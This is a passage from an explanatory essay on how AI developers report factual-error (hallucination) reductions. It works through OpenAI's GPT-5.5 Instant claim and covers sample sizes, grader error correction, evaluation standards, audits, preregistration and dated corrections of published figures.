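| Results on every set of prompts tested | The best of several results looks typical |

A model's name may not identify one fixed model. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 Instant gave the model's API name as "chat-latest". That name presumably points to whichever model is newest, so a tester who used it in May and again in July could have measured two different models. The older model can also become unavailable. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant after three months, which gave outsiders until about early August to rerun the comparison behind the 52.5% figure in ChatGPT.

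Readers need to know what share of each model's answers used search, as well as whether search was on. According to the same launch post, GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search the web. If both models could search but the new one did so more often, some of the improvement came from the extra searching. ChatGPT users would still benefit from that part, but a company that uses the model without search would not.

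For long answers, six counts per model would let readers calculate almost any rate they wanted: prompts, abstentions, claims, wrong claims, claims the grader couldn't verify, and answers with at least one error.

For the grader, the useful figures are the share of real errors it catches, *d*, and the share of correct claims it wrongly rejects, *f*. Readers can then correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

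Suppose a grader marks 5% of claims as wrong. If it catches 80% of errors and rejects 2% of correct claims, the true error rate is about 3.8%. If it instead rejects 4% of correct claims, the true error rate is about 1.3%. Readers can't do this calculation from a single agreement rate, like the 75% that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an old model gets 5% of its claims wrong and a new one gets 4% wrong. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of independent items needed per model is about

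n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Independent items per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | about 70 |
| 10% | 4.75% | about 390 |
| 2% | 0.95% | about 2,100 |
| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
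| 33% | 32% | about 34,000 |

The first three rows all show a 52.5% reduction, but the third needs about 30 times as many items as the first. The last row shows a relative reduction of about 3%, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5's responses. If about a third of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, OpenAI would have needed tens of thousands of responses to detect that reduction reliably.

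Giving both models the same prompts helps, because some prompts are harder than others for both models, and the comparison cancels out part of that variation. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 6,700 would fall to about 3,400. Outsiders can make this adjustment only if the developer publishes results for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts on which both models failed.

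Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a single mix-up or bad web page can cause errors throughout a paragraph. A tester therefore learns less from ten claims in one answer than from one claim in each of ten answers.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *m* is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same answer are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (either every claim in an answer is wrong or none is). With ten claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The tester then needs about 19,000 claims from about 1,900 answers per model, rather than the roughly 670 answers that would be enough if the claims were independent.

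Clustering also widens the confidence interval. In the earlier example of 2,000 claims per model, the interval of roughly 40% to 62% around the 52.5% assumed that the claims were independent. With the clustering above, it would be roughly 29% to 68%. A developer doesn't have to guess ρ, because it has the raw data and can calculate the interval by resampling whole answers instead of single claims.

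A claim about "high-stakes prompts" covers the wider population of such prompts, not only the ones tested, so repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking more of them. *New Report*, a February 2026 publication on statistics for AI tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test includes only some of those questions. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from a model answering the same question differently each time, but they can't show how it would do on questions it wasn't asked.

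Readers often can't do these calculations because they don't know the size of the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. OpenAI can report statistical uncertainty, since the same card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests of the model's resistance to misuse.

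### What existing standards ask for

The closest thing to an official American standard is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff, including those at developers.

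The last part of NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers how to report results, including statistical analysis of uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. NIST suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their own work on AI agents, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next.

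A group of nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside testers who run existing benchmarks. It covers several items in the table above:

- Record the model version, the company serving the model, and all settings.
- Compare an automated grader with human judgments on a representative sample.
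- Where possible, calculate the number of questions needed in advance.
- Report uncertainty, and keep full logs from both the model and the grader.
- Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

Developers must also disclose whether they used the test data during development, which is easy to overlook. A developer that spends months reducing errors on its user-flagged conversations and then reports results on the same conversations will probably overstate the improvement, even if it never trained the model on them directly.

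However, the guidance deals largely with tests of capability and excludes tests of "propensity", meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Hallucination is partly a matter of each, because whether a model gives a wrong drug dose depends on whether it knows the dose and how likely it is to guess when it doesn't. A tester could follow all of this guidance and still publish only the percentage of correct answers, leaving out how often the model guessed wrong.

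Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies to developers as well as outside testers. It adds the grader's exact version and prompt, the language and age of the questions, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for almost every result. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. (Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, especially when both models answered the same questions. An interval for the difference between them would be more informative.)

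On May 29, 24 days after the 52.5% claim, OpenAI recommended that outside evaluators disclose what a test contains, the model's reasoning setting and tools, the computing budget, and the checks they made for leaked or broken questions. OpenAI wrote this list mainly for tests of advanced capabilities and safeguards, so it isn't strictly a standard for ChatGPT's factual accuracy. But the GPT-5.5 Instant launch post gives almost nothing on the list beyond the claim and the broad subjects of the prompts.

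These documents cover much less about who may test a model and on what terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is still the main minimum standard for that. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member firms use outside assessments to confirm safety claims "where appropriate", which leaves much to the firms' discretion. Neither was written with factual errors in mind.

### How well developers comply

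This guidance is voluntary, and the available counts suggest that few follow it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

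The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' records for these pairs contained 0.0% of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6%.

These figures don't measure the factuality sections of system cards specifically, and they may slightly overstate how often developers leave settings out. The database draws on leaderboards, automatic converters and volunteer contributions, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long PDF. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature. But a result can pass this check and still lack most of the items in the table above, including the number of prompts and the grader's errors.

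Missing settings would matter less if several parties reported every result, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from the set-up or from a mistake.

AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness, also fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Because the index includes topics such as training data and computing power, the fall doesn't show that reporting on factuality got worse.

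### Checking prompts that have to stay private

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish its users' medical and legal conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare illness and the name of a town can identify someone. Publishing the prompts would also spoil them as a test, since developers could train later models on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute concludes that testers must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this risk substantially.

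One solution, proposed in *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, is for AI companies to hand their internal tests to an outside organisation that would keep the tests private, run them and publish the results. The organisation could then test many companies' models, which would fill the biggest gap in OpenAI's factuality figures. But if the prompts were real ChatGPT conversations, testing Google's or Anthropic's models would mean sending those conversations to their servers, which few users would expect. Private tests work better with questions that experts have written for the purpose. Unless the organisation chose the prompts itself, its results would also reflect any bias in the developer's choice.

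NIST has started its own sealed programme, AI Technology Evaluation. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), developers volunteer their models for testing on data they haven't seen. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to make the results public. The first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video, and language tasks are due later, so the programme can't yet check a claim about a chatbot's factual errors.

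For real conversations, it would be better to have an auditor examine the data inside the developer's systems, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could draw a new sample of prompts by the developer's stated rule, recount the results from the logs, and have experts re-mark a random sample of claims. Those claims would have to include some that the grader had approved, or the auditor would never find the errors the grader missed. At five minutes each, 1,000 claims would take about 83 hours. That is roughly two weeks of full-time work for one expert, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford even at doctors' and lawyers' rates.

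Some users would still object to a stranger reading their conversations. The developer could include only users who had agreed, though those users might ask different questions from everyone else. The auditor would publish only counts and a judgment on whether the counts support the claim. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could also check a factuality test, if their agreements let them publish an unfavourable result.

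A developer could run ten other tests without reporting them, and neither a sealed run nor an audit of the reported test would reveal this. Registering the test in advance addresses the problem. Before seeing any results, the developer would publish its sets of prompts (or a description of them), the formula, the older model for comparison and its choice of figure to announce. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later check the file against the hash to confirm that the developer had used the same prompts, without the public seeing them.

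A developer tests its models constantly during training, so it could run a test privately and register it afterwards. To rule this out, the developer could finish the model and then commit to testing it on the next 2,000 conversations that users flag. Nobody could have run the test early, because the prompts wouldn't exist yet. This might delay the announcement by days or weeks, depending on how often users flag errors, and companies racing to release models would dislike that. They could instead launch on time and publish the factuality figure later.

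Registration is rare in AI testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it best practice, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their database.

Independent audits also need funding. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and charities can't be relied on to fund an audit of every launch. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum getting it started. This would make auditors less dependent on any one developer, but the industry would still have influence because the companies could collectively stop contributing if they disliked the results. Letting someone outside the industry choose the auditors would help.

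### Why corrections need dates

Developers sometimes have to correct their figures, and readers need to know when and why. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and published it again with different numbers. Forlini, writing in Fortune, used archived copies to trace the hallucination rates:

| Copy of the launch post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
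|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% | 7.4 points |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates. A reader of the post could have reported 79% fewer hallucinations on the first evening and 66% fewer a day later. The edit made the relative improvement look bigger even though the gap between the two models had shrunk.

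OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", and that the edits were fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Noise is not a convincing explanation for this change. Chance alone would regularly move a rate from 4.2% to 2% only if the test had fewer than about 500 independent items. Both models' rates also fell by similar amounts and then returned to exactly their original values. A switch between two set-ups or two scoring methods seems more likely, but OpenAI didn't publish an explanation that would confirm this or rule it out.

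Some of the other edits improved the scores of Anthropic's models, and one roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, so this doesn't seem to be a simple attempt to make Astra look better. OpenAI said it might reverse that edit because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes to scores are normal but that companies should report what changed.

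OpenAI handles corrections better in the Astra system card, which opens with a dated change log. On September 22, OpenAI recorded that it had revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, its health test, because of a "misconfiguration". The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers could still find the old results. The HealthBench entry would be more useful if it gave the old and new scores and described the misconfiguration. No entry through September 29 mentions hallucination rates.

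Outside testers also need change logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers in which the first digit changes when a test's design changes significantly. By that rule, Artificial Analysis should arguably have called its October update to AA-Omniscience version 2.0 instead of 1.1, since it halved the number of questions and most models' scores fell. OpenAI cites a good example from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up.

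### The GPT-5.5 Instant claim, rewritten

In its original claim, OpenAI gave the size of the drop in hallucinated claims (52.5%), the names of the two models and the kind of prompts. A version that outsiders could check would look something like this, with blanks where OpenAI gave no figure or detail in words:

> In ____ 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, version ____, and GPT-5.3 Instant, version ____, at reasoning effort ____ and with web search ____. Both models answered the same ____ difficult prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI selected the prompts by ____ and [had / had not] used them in training. GPT-5.3 Instant abstained on ____ prompts and made ____ factual claims, of which ____% were wrong. GPT-5.5 Instant abstained on ____ prompts and made ____ factual claims, of which ____% were wrong. This is a relative reduction of 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval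 of ____ to ____ that allows for several claims per answer. The share of answers with at least one error went from ____% to ____%. The grader was ____, with web access. When people checked a random sample of ____ claims, it had missed ____% of the errors and rejected ____% of the correct claims. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations users had flagged and ____% on OpenAI's primary set of fact-heavy prompts.

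This version assumes that "fewer" refers to the rate of wrong claims, as the system card suggests, and not the number. Readers may be able to estimate a few of the missing percentages from the card's chart, but only OpenAI can provide the rest.

All of this is too long for a launch post, but it would fit easily in a system card. In the launch post, OpenAI could write that on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, ____ % of GPT-5.5 Instant's factual claims were wrong, down from ____ % for GPT-5.3 Instant. That is about as short as the sentence OpenAI published, and readers would learn from it how often the new model was still wrong.
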